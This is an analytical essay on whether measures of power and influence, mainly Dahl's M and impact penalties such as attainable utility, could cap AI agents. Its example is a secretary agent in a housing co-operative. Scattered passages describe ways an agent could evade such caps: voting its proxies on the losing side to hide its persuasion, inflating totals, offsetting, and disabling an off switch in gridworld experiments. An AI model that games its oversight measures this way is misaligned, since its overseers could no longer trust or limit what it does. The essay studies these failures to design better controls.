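# Measures of power and influence as limits on AI agents

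## What a limit on influence needs from its measure

Measures of power and influence describe numerically how far one actor can change what other people do or what a group decides. Political scientists, game theorists and social network researchers have proposed them since the 1950s, mostly to describe legislators, voters and community members. Some give the probability that one person's request changes another's behaviour. Others count how often a voter would decide a ballot, or describe how well placed someone is to pass on messages.

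Measures of power and influence could also be used to limit AI systems that act with some independence. If a company, a regulator or a residents' association could measure how much influence each of a system's actions carries, it could set a total in advance and stop the system when it reaches that total. Whether any existing measure is suitable depends on what such a limit requires.

### An agent in a housing co-operative

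An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as sending messages, buying things or voting, with some independence. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program that produces text, with a set of tools. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for such agents, describes how they run in a loop. A control program gives the model the user's task and the record of everything so far. The model's output names the next tool to use, such as one that reads an email or makes a bank transfer. The control program runs the tool and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. Commercial assistants such as Muse and Gemini Spark handle everyday errands this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 specialists from 13 countries,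 adds in its glossary that agents make plans, cope with uncertain results and can delegate to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

A hypothetical housing co-operative has 200 residents, each with one vote in the assembly. A motion passes if more than half of the votes cast support it, and a committee of seven residents runs the building between assemblies. The co-operative's secretary is an AI agent that writes to residents about repairs, fees and coming votes. It holds proxy votes, which absent residents have authorised it to cast, and some of those residents let it decide how to vote. It also passes messages among committee members, who rarely meet, and drafts the agenda for each assembly. A human secretary could do all of this, and might end up controlling the co-operative if few residents took an active part.

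### Why cap an agent whatever its goals

Residents who worry about that outcome could try to give the agent better goals or restrict what it can do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on when AI systems would seek power, calls these approaches motivation control and option control. He thinks researchers have focused too much on the extremes of trusting an AI system with any amount of power or assuming the worst about its motives. In ordinary life, people combine the two approaches by making crime difficult and also teaching their children that it is wrong.

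A cap, meaning any fixed upper limit on an agent, is a form of option control. It is appealing because it still works if everyone has misjudged the agent's goals. The usual argument for such a safeguard is that power helps with almost any goal, so an agent may pursue it even though nobody intended that. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests this claim by asking what a rational agent would do if its final goals were drawn at random. He finds some truth in it, whereas the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad had found the earlier arguments weak. But he also proves that nobody can always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. This limits predictions about agents, and it should also worry anyone designing a cap, because a measure that ignores goals altogether cannot rank some pairs of actions.

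*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives another argument for caps. In its model, the designer cannot write down everything people care about, so the AI system maximises an imperfect stand-in. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to produce a catastrophe, while one that acts at random does little harm. For example, an incompetent coding agent working on an electricity grid would struggle to get a single change accepted. Restricting capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and yields valuable results. This is a theorem about a very capable system in a mathematical model, which is very different from the case of a co-operative's secretary, and it leaves open how to find the right amount in practice.

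People can also lose influence when no system seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes firms, states and cultural institutions replacing human work and judgement with AI step by step, until they no longer depend on people and stop serving them. In the co-operative, the equivalent would be residents no longer coming to meetings because the secretary handles everything. Giving the agent better goals would do little to prevent this.

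### Why money is easier to cap

Operators already restrict agents by least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and permissions its current task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* places it first among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, the secretary can send letters but cannot access the co-operative's bank account. The principle limits which tools the agent has, but not how much it does with them. A secretary has to write to residents, so even the tightest permissions leave it able to sway them.

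Operators also use budgets, which cap a running total. The charge is the amount that one action deducts from the budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) gives everyday examples: a purchasing agent that may spend at most $500, an agent for handling faults that may make at most 20 changes to a live system, and a research agent that may make at most 100 paid calls to outside services. *Agent Contracts* (2026) extends the idea to computing time and tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

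These quantities suit a budget well because one dollar is worth the same as another, a buyer can usually see the price before paying, and the total spent only rises. Such a budget can also hold when agents delegate work. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if each agent's own costs plus what it allots to its helpers stay within its budget, the whole tree of agents stays within the top agent's budget, however often they retry.

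Agents sometimes exceed even these caps, and *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 such incidents. Suppose an agent allots $50 to a helper for a purchase, receives no answer in time, takes the $50 back and spends it elsewhere. If the helper's purchase then goes through, the agent has spent the same $50 twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* proposes keeping the money in reserve until the outcome is certain.

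A letter to a resident has no price that could measure its influence. It may change her vote, make her surer of it, or be thrown away, depending on her earlier doubts and what her neighbours tell her. Researchers have measured effects of this sort, but only on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists an experiment in which 1,242 people answered trivia questions. Talking to an AI system moved their beliefs by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for talking to another person. In another experiment on its list, with 8,221 participants, AI-written political propaganda moved opinion by 21.2 points and real covert propaganda by 23. Both experiments took place in controlled settings, and evidence from real life is limited. The co-operative can use averages over thousands of strangers to guess roughly what letters do, but not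 to find out what one letter did to the resident in flat 14.

### Power and influence

Anyone setting a limit on power or influence first needs to distinguish the two. Power is the ability to change what others do or what a group decides, whether or not the holder uses it. Influence is the change an actor actually makes. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024), a philosophical account of AI and power, concentrates on power over people. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can affect how well his life goes, alter his options, or shape his beliefs and desires. The co-operative's agent can clearly do the last two, since its agendas alter the assembly's options and its letters shape what residents believe.

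Suppose the agent holds 30 proxies and leaves them unused, and the other 170 votes split 90 to 80 in favour of a motion to take out a loan. The motion passes. If the agent had cast its 30 votes against, the motion would have failed by 110 to 90, so the agent had power over the loan that it did not use.

A limit on power can act early, because the co-operative can refuse the agent a thirty-first proxy months before any vote. But it also restricts an agent that would never have misused the votes. A limit on influence leaves unused abilities alone, but it can only act once effects are visible, which may be late or never.

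A list of what the agent holds also doesn't settle how much power it has. In *The role of power in social explanation*, Menge examines theories that ground power in the use of force, access to resources or collective acceptance. He concludes that none of them identifies a stable capacity, one that works in much the same way across many social settings. The 30 proxies are a small example. They can decide a close vote but not a landslide, and they become worthless if the assembly abolishes proxy voting.

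### Ceilings, budgets and shares

The co-operative could set a ceiling on what the agent holds at any moment, such as 10 proxies. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes this kind of ceiling on a broader property, the degree of agency that developers may build into a system, which regulators would enforce much as they enforce emission standards. The co-operative could instead set a budget that the agent's actions use up, so that each letter deducts something and the agent stops writing when nothing remains. Or it could limit the agent's share of a total to which other people also contribute, such as 5 per cent of the votes cast at any assembly.

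An agent can stay within a limit on its number of proxies and still exceed a limit on its share of the vote. Ten proxies are 5 per cent of the vote when all 200 residents of the co-operative take part, but 25 per cent when only 40 votes are cast, so low turnout can put the agent over its share limit without any action on its part. A limit of 10 proxies per agent also allows ten agents to hold half the votes in the assembly between them.

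A limit expressed as a share catches relative disempowerment, which the other forms miss. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people keep considerable wealth while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions, which can happen without any single agent exceeding a budget. But an agent can lower its share by inflating the total. If a secretary may write at most a tenth of all letters about the loan, it can write more by encouraging residents to write more of their own.

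### Six tests for a measure

Whichever form the limit takes, it needs a number, and a measure has to pass six tests before its number can do the work.

The first requirement is *attribution*, which means someone must be able to trace the effect to this agent. Part of this is technical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends unique, verifiable identifiers for agents, with credentials that expire and that an agent cannot pass on. With these, the co-operative can prove which agent sent the letter about the loan, but not that the letter changed the vote of a resident who also talked to two neighbours and read the newspaper.

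The measure must give its reading before the action, or at least in time to stop it. This is the *timing* test. Software that budgets tokens passes it by reserving a cautious estimate before each call. In a trial in *Token Budgets*, two such systems each refused all 30 calls, and none went out. The co-operative finds out what a letter did only when the assembly counts the votes, if it finds out at all, and by then it may have signed for the loan. It could deduct the largest plausible effect from the budget when the letter leaves and restore the excess later, but with such cautious deductions, even reminders about bicycle storage would soon use up the budget.

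Every claim that an agent changed something also compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so a measure must state this *baseline*. Suppose the agent does cast its 30 proxies against the loan, and the motion fails by 110 to 90. If nobody would have cast those votes in its absence, the loan would have passed by 90 to 80, and the agent blocked it. If the 30 absent residents would have come in person and voted 22 against and 8 in favour, the loan would have failed anyway, by 102 to 98, and the agent did not change the result. Both baselines are reasonable. Robert Dahl's M is the probability of a response if the actor acts minus its probability if the actor does not, and the second probability still depends on the choice of baseline. AI safety researchers meet the same difficulty with impact measures, which penalise an agent for departing from a baseline. *A Fair Objective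 for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also objects that such measures track what the agent's actions foreclose from the agent's own point of view, when they should track what people remain able to achieve.

*Additivity* means that charges add up across actions and across people. Amounts of money already do this. Influence may not, since a second letter to the same resident may do less than the first, or may be the one that persuades her. Small effects on many people cause a different problem. Lazar gives the example of an evenly divided electorate, where an actor who shifts each voter by a fraction of a per cent has little power over any one voter but a good deal over the result. In the co-operative, making each of 200 residents one percentage point more likely to vote for one side gains that side two votes on average, enough to turn a defeat by 101 to 99 into a victory. A measure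 that rounds small effects down to zero would charge nothing for this.

A single budget also needs a *common unit*, so that the effects of the agent's letters, proxies, relayed messages and agendas can be added together. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which deals with software agents, proposes separate budgets for money, risk and human attention. It combines them in one formula using weights, which it describes as organisational policy and "not universal constants". The co-operative would likewise have to decide how many letters equal one proxy, because physics could not settle the number. Keeping a separate budget for each kind of action avoids the question, but an agent could then make modest use of each kind and still dominate a vote through the combined effect.

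The sixth test is *resistance to gaming*, which means the agent must not be able to lower the reading easily while keeping the influence. Goodhart's law describes the general problem, that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. This can happen without bad intent. If the co-operative counts letters, and the agent does better at its task by reaching more residents, anything that steers the agent by results will favour uncounted routes, such as one long circular in place of twenty notes, or a remark to a talkative committee member. The less visible forms of influence are also the hardest to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30 per cent noticed the slant.

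## Dahl's definition: the change in what another person does

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl made the comparison with what would have happened otherwise part of the definition of power. He wanted a definition close to what people ordinarily mean by the word and precise enough for research, but he was not sure this was possible. The word had so many meanings in so many cultures that it might refer to more than one thing, and he knew students of the subject who privately thought it a "bottomless swamp". He used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably.

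For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to act differently from how B would have acted anyway. In his first example, a man stands on a street corner and commands all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but people would think him mentally ill if he claimed to have made them do it. In his second, a policeman at an intersection where most cars normally go straight orders everyone to turn, and they turn. Drivers did what both men commanded, but only the policeman has power over them, because they would have kept right without the first man's command.

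The co-operative's secretary can be in either position. If it writes to ask residents to pay the monthly fee, and they all pay by standing order, it is like the man on the corner, because they would have paid anyway. Telling the two cases apart means distinguishing a cause from a coincidence, a problem philosophers have argued over since Hume. Dahl says he is avoiding that problem, and he uses probabilities instead.

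### Base, means, scope and amount

According to Dahl, the statement that the President has power over Congress is true but not very informative, and a fuller statement has four parts. The *base* is everything the actor could draw on, such as the President's veto, the jobs he can hand out, or his charm. The *means* is what he does with the base, such as threatening a veto or promising a job. The *scope* is the set of responses he can bring about, such as Congress passing a bill or holding hearings. The *amount* is a probability, such as a 9 in 10 chance that the Senate will let a veto stand if the President promises a judgeship to five key senators.

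In the co-operative, the secretary's base includes its 30 proxies, the residents' addresses and the job of drafting agendas. Its means are the letters it sends and the votes it casts. The scope of its power over the resident in flat 14 might include how she votes on the loan and whether she pays her fee on time, but not what she cooks. A base has no effect until someone uses it. Dahl thought we can learn about power by comparing bases only to the extent that we can infer from them how people will respond.

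For the amount, he takes the simplest case, in which A either does something or does not, and B either responds or does not. Call the probability that B responds if A acts p1, and the probability that B responds if A does not act p2. The amount of power, which Dahl labels M after the German *Macht*, is then

M = p1 − p2.

Suppose the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the President appeals for it on national television, and a 0.1 chance if he does not. His M is the difference between the two, 0.3.

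Dahl's other example is a student called Jones, who has 1 chance in 100 of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1 in 100, so M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, it rises to 99 in 100, and M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M is always specific to a means and a response, so the secretary has a separate M for each combination, such as changing a resident's vote on the loan by sending her a letter.

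Dahl also assumes that nothing else relevant in Jones's life changes between the two cases, which he can stipulate because the example is invented. But nobody can both threaten and not threaten the same student over the same holidays, so anyone applying M to real people, or to an AI agent, has to estimate at least one of the two probabilities.

### Time, connection and negative power

Dahl adds two seemingly obvious conditions. A must act before B responds, and there must be some connection between A and B. He leaves "connection" undefined, since its practical use is to rule out many supposed cases of power early in an inquiry.

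The condition about time matters more. Dahl imagines a company whose president announces new policies, and his top officials comply at once, but the head of the sales department had suggested every one of the policies to him first. The co-operative could make the same mistake about its secretary. If the agent sends out every proposal and the residents usually accept them, the agent may seem to run the building even if the committee's chair dictated the proposals the day before. Conversely, the chair could be announcing ideas that the agent had put to her. The co-operative would need a dated record of who proposed what to whom to know which had happened.

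M has a maximum of 1, when B always does what A wants and would never have done it otherwise, and is 0 when A's action makes no difference. It can fall as low as −1, for example if Dahl's son always goes swimming when Dahl asks him to stay at home on Saturday and mow the lawn, but would have stayed at home if nobody had asked. Dahl calls this negative power, and mentions that people often credited Stalin with it over the American Congress, whose votes on foreign aid were said to move against his wishes. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, describes it as a spite reaction and points out that A can still exploit it by ordering the opposite of what he wants.

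If the co-operative deducted the signed value of M from an agent's budget, an agent that provoked residents into voting the other way would get some of its budget back. An agent that understood its readers could do this on purpose. The co-operative would therefore have to deduct the absolute value of M.

Dahl's formula also leaves out the actor's intent. Researchers have to choose which response counts as positive, and Dahl says they will often consider what the actor wanted, but need not. The social theorist Steven Lukes thought the definition too broad because it included unintended influence. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, replies that "getting" someone to do something implies a purpose. That is a fair point about the word, but Dahl states that M is independent of A's intent, so Lukes seems to be right that the formula includes unintended influence. This breadth is an advantage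 for a cap, which has to work whatever the agent's goals.

Because the definition is so broad, M also includes harmless and welcome effects. *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015) stresses that Dahl's concept does not require compulsion and implies nothing about what B prefers. Suppose a reminder from the secretary raises the chance that a forgetful resident pays her fee on time from 0.70 to 0.95. The secretary's M is 0.25. A misleading letter that changes the chance that she votes for the loan by the same amount also has an M of 0.25.

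### Ten students and the parking police

A single scale would help in deciding which of two actors has more power. Dahl says it would have to combine the scope of the responses, the number of people who respond, and the change in probability, but he argues that there is no valid way to combine them.

Dahl compares his own power with that of the New Haven police. He can get each of 10 students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, with a probability close to one, when they would rather leave for New York. The police can stop about half of the drivers who park near his office from staying past the legal limit. He concludes that no one can say whether he or the police have more power without being ready to treat the students and the drivers as comparable.

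Multiplying the number of people by the change in probability doesn't settle how to compare power over different acts, because it counts every act equally. Ten students times a change of nearly 1 gives about 10. If 60 drivers would otherwise overstay and the police stop half of them, that gives 30. The police would then be three times as powerful, but only if a student giving up a weekend counts the same as a driver moving a car.

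Power is harder to compare when actors influence different people or get different responses. If Dahl could persuade 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education, nobody would think this equal to persuading 49 senators. To illustrate differences in scope, he imagines that he can get his son to bathe every evening and brush his teeth, while a neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. Dahl leads two to one if we count responses. Under a stricter rule, one scope is greater only if it contains everything in the other and at least one thing more. Neither father has the greater scope by that rule, and the same will be true of most pairs of actors.

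Changes in probability are easier to compare. If the people and the response are the same, the actor with the larger M has more power. Dahl supposes there is a 0.6 chance that two-thirds of the Democratic senators will back the President on aid to education. Dahl, a Yale professor, can do nothing to change it. If Lyndon Johnson, then the majority leader, uses all his skill to support the measure, the chance might rise to 0.8. Johnson therefore has more power than Dahl over these senators on this issue. If A outranks B and B outranks C in such a ranking, A also outranks C.

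Dahl leaves it to the researcher to decide what is comparable, based on the purpose of the research. He criticises a well-known study of a large southern city for making this decision carelessly. Its author asked local leaders which ten people out of forty they would choose to decide on a project facing the community, and inferred from the answers that a small group ran the city. If he had asked separately about taxes, schools and new industry, he might have found three different groups.

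A researcher who chooses badly which responses to treat as comparable gets an uninteresting result, but the co-operative's choice would determine what its secretary may do. If it treats all votes as comparable, moving a resident by five points on bicycle storage uses as much of the agent's budget as moving her by five points on the loan. The agent may then have nothing left for reminders when the loan comes up, or plenty left to influence that vote. M by itself supports only separate budgets, one for each kind of response from each group of people.

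### Ranking 34 senators

In a paper with James March and David Nasatir, Dahl tried to use the idea to rank American senators by their influence over the Senate's decisions, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy. They studied the 34 senators who had served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954.

In theory, a senator can do one of three things before a vote: work for a bill, work against it, or do nothing. Let p1 be the probability that the Senate passes the bill if he works for it, p2 the probability if he works against it, and p3 the probability if he does nothing. His power when he works for bills is p1 − p3, and his power when he works against them is p3 − p2. Dahl adds the two together and calls the sum M*. In the sum p3 cancels, which leaves

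M* = p1 − p2.

If the Senate passes 70 per cent of the bills that a senator works for and 40 per cent of those he works against, his M* is 0.3, the difference between the two rates. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how often bills pass when he does nothing.

Nobody had kept a systematic record of what senators did before votes, so the researchers took each senator's recorded vote, the roll call, as a sign of what he had worked for. A roll call shows only yes or no, so it cannot show that a senator did nothing, but M* seemed not to need that information.

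The cancellation depends on p3 being the same for the bills a senator supports and the bills he opposes, and it often won't be. A senator who takes up hopeless causes might raise the chance of passage from 5 to 25 per cent for bills he supports and lower it from 95 to 75 per cent for bills he opposes. He shifts the chance by 20 points in his favour each time, but his M* is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which suggests that his support hurts a bill.

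In the end, the three researchers compared senators in pairs instead of using M*. In the usual case, one senator outranked another if the Senate passed bills more often when he was in favour and the other was against than when their positions were reversed. The researchers ignored the difference between positive and negative power. Of the 561 possible pairs among the 34 senators, they tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for tax.

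The results were roughly what people who knew the Senate expected. Walter George, whom nearly every seasoned observer thought the most powerful senator, came first on tax and in the top group on foreign policy. Five of the six senators who had sat on the Finance Committee for at least five years were in the top group on tax. The two lists also differed a good deal, which supports Dahl's view that a statement about power needs a scope. Warren Magnuson, for example, tied for first on foreign policy but was in the bottom group on tax.

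### The chameleon

Using votes in place of earlier activity can produce a wrong ranking, even though Dahl's results are plausible. Dahl describes an imaginary senator, the chameleon, who takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote, and votes the same way. If he always guesses right, the method ranks him highest, although the Senate has power over him and he has none over it.

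Suppose there are 100 bills, of which 60 pass. The chameleon votes for those 60 and against the other 40. The Senate passed every bill he voted for and none that he voted against, so his M* is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible. If he had stayed at home, the same 60 bills would have passed, so his real power is 0.

The satellite, who follows one powerful colleague, is a special case. Clyde Hoey ranked in the top group on both subjects, as George did. If Hoey had copied George's votes, he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anyone. Dahl says he has no evidence that Hoey did so, and the roll calls could not have provided any. A satellite also breaks the assumption, common in the study of voting power, that people vote independently. Bovens and Beisbart (2007) try to do without this assumption in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*.

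A measure that counts agreement as influence can give its highest score to a chameleon, which has no influence. Suppose the co-operative deducts from its secretary's influence budget whenever its 30 proxies go to the winning side. A secretary that follows residents' correspondence closely may predict most results, and if it votes with the expected majority out of deference, it will use up its budget without changing anything. Counting how often the committee accepts the agent's recommendations has the same flaw, because an agent that recommends what the committee was about to do anyway will have a perfect record.

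The meter can also read too low. Suppose the secretary wants the loan, and its letters persuade enough residents that the motion will pass easily. The secretary then casts all 30 proxies against the motion, which passes by 110 to 90. The meter shows no influence because those votes went to the losing side, although the letters may have decided the outcome. An agent that understood how the co-operative was measuring its influence could do this deliberately and still get the result it wanted.

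In Dahl's terms, the remedy is to count the chameleon as doing nothing and to estimate power only from cases where someone worked for a result. This requires observing what people did before the vote, and Dahl doubted that such observations would exist in large numbers for any institution if they did not exist for the Senate. AI agents are a partial exception, since operators can keep a complete record of what an agent read, wrote and sent. That record would show whether the secretary lobbied for the loan or only guessed the outcome, but not what the secretary's letters changed.

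### Can the concept survive its measurement?

Dahl closes with a conversation between a theorist, C, and a strict "operationalist", O, who wants concepts tied to the procedures that measure them. C claims that M defines power adequately, at least in principle. O answers that "in principle" covers many practical difficulties, and that the data may not exist. C says that the observations are hard to make but break no law of nature. O replies that the chance of making enough of them for the Senate is negligible, and C agrees. C also accepts O's conclusion that researchers will have to adapt their measures to the data they have, and will end up with many kinds of power that they cannot strictly compare.

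O asks why researchers should keep the concept when they could talk about Power 1, Power 2 and so on, and stop pretending that power is like mass in physics. C would keep it, arguing that the difficulties show only that people can seldom observe M, not that M is defective. In C's view, M still provides a standard for judging the measures researchers actually use, so that they know where these go wrong and can look for better ones.

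O's forecast about measures has proved right. Macrae and Price (1959), in *Scale positions and "power" in the senate*, reexamined Dahl's concept in the same journal and emphasized how difficult it is to define power operationally. Dahl himself used six working definitions of influence in *Who Governs?*, his 1961 book on New Haven. Baldwin argues that the long dispute that followed was mostly about such definitions, chiefly one of the six, and hardly touched the 1957 concept. Some later research avoids the word "power" altogether. Volden and Wiseman (2018), in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Senate*, score senators from 1973 to 2015 on how effective they are as lawmakers, which is narrower than power.

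C still has the stronger argument about the concept, and the chameleon is the best evidence for it. The chameleon's score of 1 is an error only because M, correctly calculated, is 0. Without M, we would have no reason to fault Power 1 and would conclude that the chameleon has a lot of it.

But C is defending a tool for research, and a researcher can publish a defective measure along with a list of its defects. The co-operative would have to decide from the number whether to stop its secretary, so it needs to know in which direction the number is likely to be wrong. If the meter overstates the influence of a secretary that only follows the majority, the residents lose some help with their letters. If it understates the influence of one that has been persuading them, they may sign for a loan they would otherwise have turned down.

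## Charging an agent for the changes it causes

M describes one person and one response, but the co-operative has to deduct a single amount from the budget. To calculate that amount, it lists the responses that count, fixes a baseline, and estimates the probability of each response with the agent's action and under the baseline. It then multiplies each difference by the number of people affected and adds up the results.

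Suppose a heating company offers the residents individual contracts, and the secretary writes to all 200 of them recommending that they sign. Signing is the only response on the list, and the baseline is that the secretary doesn't send this letter. A resident signs with probability 0.16 if the letter arrives and 0.10 if it doesn't, so M is 0.06, which adds up to 12 over 200 residents. The company would have won about 20 contracts without the letter and now wins about 32, so the co-operative deducts 12 from the agent's budget.

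The agent isn't charged for changes to anything missing from the list. If the letter also leads some residents to skip the next assembly, and nobody listed attendance, the secretary isn't charged for that. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes that insurers price each action of an AI agent before it happens, and puts the list in the contract. The list includes things such as accounts, databases and messages to third parties, and the agent pays only for actions that change one of them in a way it can't freely undo. Chen's charge is for expected losses, not for influence on people, but it also leaves out changes to anything that isn't listed.

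The co-operative has to take the absolute value of each resident's change in probability before adding the changes up. Suppose the letter makes 100 residents 6 percentage points more likely to sign and irritates the other 100, making them 6 points less likely. The average change is zero, but the absolute changes add up to 12 contracts.

### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can change the charge by a factor of several. AI safety researchers studied this choice in the late 2010s while trying to stop agents from causing damage that nobody had thought to forbid, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Their impact measures lowered an agent's reward more the further it departed from a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared several baselines in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds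 where an agent moves from square to square.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. Most penalties that used the starting state led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change and the penalties also counted changes the agent didn't cause. In the co-operative, no resident had signed when the secretary began, so this baseline charges the secretary for all 32 contracts. The secretary could reduce its charge by talking residents out of contracts they had chosen for themselves.

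A second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This removes the incentive to interfere, but the agent may now undo its own work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase differs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Under many of the penalties, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put it back to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

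To avoid offsetting, they used a baseline from Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at this step only. The agent then receives a penalty for each action once, when it takes the action. With this stepwise baseline, the agent avoided offsetting the vase under all the penalties.

The stepwise baseline has two weaknesses. First, it can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, doing nothing at that later step would also have led to a broken vase, so the agent isn't penalized for the damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what follows from both the action and doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on, and compare everything that happens. Second, doing nothing may itself be a disaster. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing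 nothing means a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. If the secretary is the only one who renews the building's heating, then without its letter the radiators go cold and most residents rush to sign something. Even a letter that presses them hard makes them hardly more likely to sign than they would have been without it.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing "do nothing" with something sensible, such as following the road, but say this is hard to define for every task. Chen's version is a safe default fixed in the contract for each kind of action, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or drafting a payment for someone to approve instead of paying an invoice. The operator can't change the default after seeing the charge. Another possible baseline, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes to a 2021 blog post by Kosoy,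 is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy meant it as a standard for judging performance. It would make a poor baseline for influence if the human approves everything, because the agent would be charged nothing for a letter that the committee's chair would have sent unread.

Suppose the secretary had earlier forwarded the heating company's leaflet, and only 4 per cent of residents would have signed without it. Suppose also that an ordinary assistant would have sent a neutral notice of the offer, and 13 per cent would have signed as a result. The same letter then has four different charges.

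| Baseline | Chance of signing under the baseline | Charge for the letter, in contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed since the agent started | 0 | 32 |
| The agent has never done anything | 0.04 | 24 |
| The agent doesn't send this letter | 0.10 | 12 |
| An ordinary assistant sends a neutral notice | 0.13 | 6 |

Of these, the stepwise baseline suits a running total best. With it, the co-operative deducts 12 contracts for the leaflet and another 12 for the letter, which add up to the 24 that the secretary has brought about. If the co-operative instead deducted the whole difference from a world without the agent after each action, it would deduct 12 and then 24, charging for the leaflet twice. The neutral notice is a better baseline for duties that someone has to perform, because the co-operative then charges only for how the secretary performs them. But the co-operative must decide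 in advance what a neutral notice looks like, or the standard will drift as residents get used to pushier letters.

None of these baselines reduces the secretary's penalty when it corrects a mistake. If it finds that the heating offer is bad and writes again to warn people, the second letter has its own M and adds to the penalty, which is measured in contracts. Refunding the first penalty would bring back offsetting, so the co-operative would do better to let a person authorise corrections and exempt those from the penalty.

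### Charging for power instead

M counts changes in what residents do, whereas the penalties in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments measured changes in what the agent could do. The crudest penalty measured only whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, so breaking one vase incurred the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred. In a gridworld where the agent had to push a box out of its way, this penalty failed under every baseline. The agent pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it, as readily as it pushed the box somewhere retrievable.

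Attainable utility, the measure that Turner and his co-authors proposed, works better. It takes a set R of arbitrary goals and works out, for each goal r, the best result the agent could achieve from a given state s, written V_r(s). The penalty is the average change:

d = (1/|R|) × Σ |V_r(baseline state) − V_r(present state)|.

Suppose the secretary collects ten more proxies. This raises both its chance of getting the loan passed and its chance of blocking it from 0.4 to 0.7, but does not change its chance of achieving a third goal, moving the bicycle racks. The penalty is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.2. The secretary incurs this penalty before it casts any votes, so it is a penalty for power. The heating letter may incur no penalty, because 12 new contracts leave the secretary no better placed to achieve anything. A co-operative that worries about both power and influence would need a penalty for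 each.

Krakovna and colleagues also tested whether these penalties led an agent to disable its own off switch. When the baseline was an agent that had never acted, the agent disabled the switch under penalties that counted only losses of ability, but not under penalties that counted both losses and gains. This is another reason to use absolute values, though Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing every change also hinders good ones. They present the results as a proof of concept, since all of them come from very small worlds in which the experimenters knew exactly what would happen if the agent did nothing.

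Attainable utility is still used as a component of larger designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends it to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world, and makes it one of five separate objectives, ranked so that low impact comes before doing the task well. According to the paper, learning accurate scores for each objective remains difficult. For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) finds that researchers have mostly examined side effects during testing, for example by replacing an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them. Such tests can show that an agent is careless, but they don't assign a penalty to its next action.

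### Measuring the effect on people

The 0.16 and 0.10 in the example are invented, and the co-operative would have to estimate the real values. The standard method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the letter. The difference in signing rates between people who get it and people who don't estimates M.

By convention, a trial should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call its power, in a sense unrelated to Dahl's, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect that isn't there. For those error rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

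n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)².

With p1 = 0.16 and p2 = 0.10, this is 7.84 × 0.2244 / 0.0036, or about 490. The co-operative would need nearly 1,000 residents but has 200. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller effects are much harder to detect.

| Signing rate without and with the letter | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 25% | about 100 |
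| 10% and 16% | about 490 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |
| 10% and 10.1% | about 1.4 million |

A platform with tens of millions of users is large enough for even the bottom row. It can measure tiny average effects on things it records itself, such as clicks, purchases and subscriptions, if it can withhold the message from a random group. Trials of AI persuasion are usually smaller but look for larger effects, as the propaganda experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* did. Neither kind of trial can measure the effect on a secret ballot or a one-time decision, or a change of mind that shows up years later.

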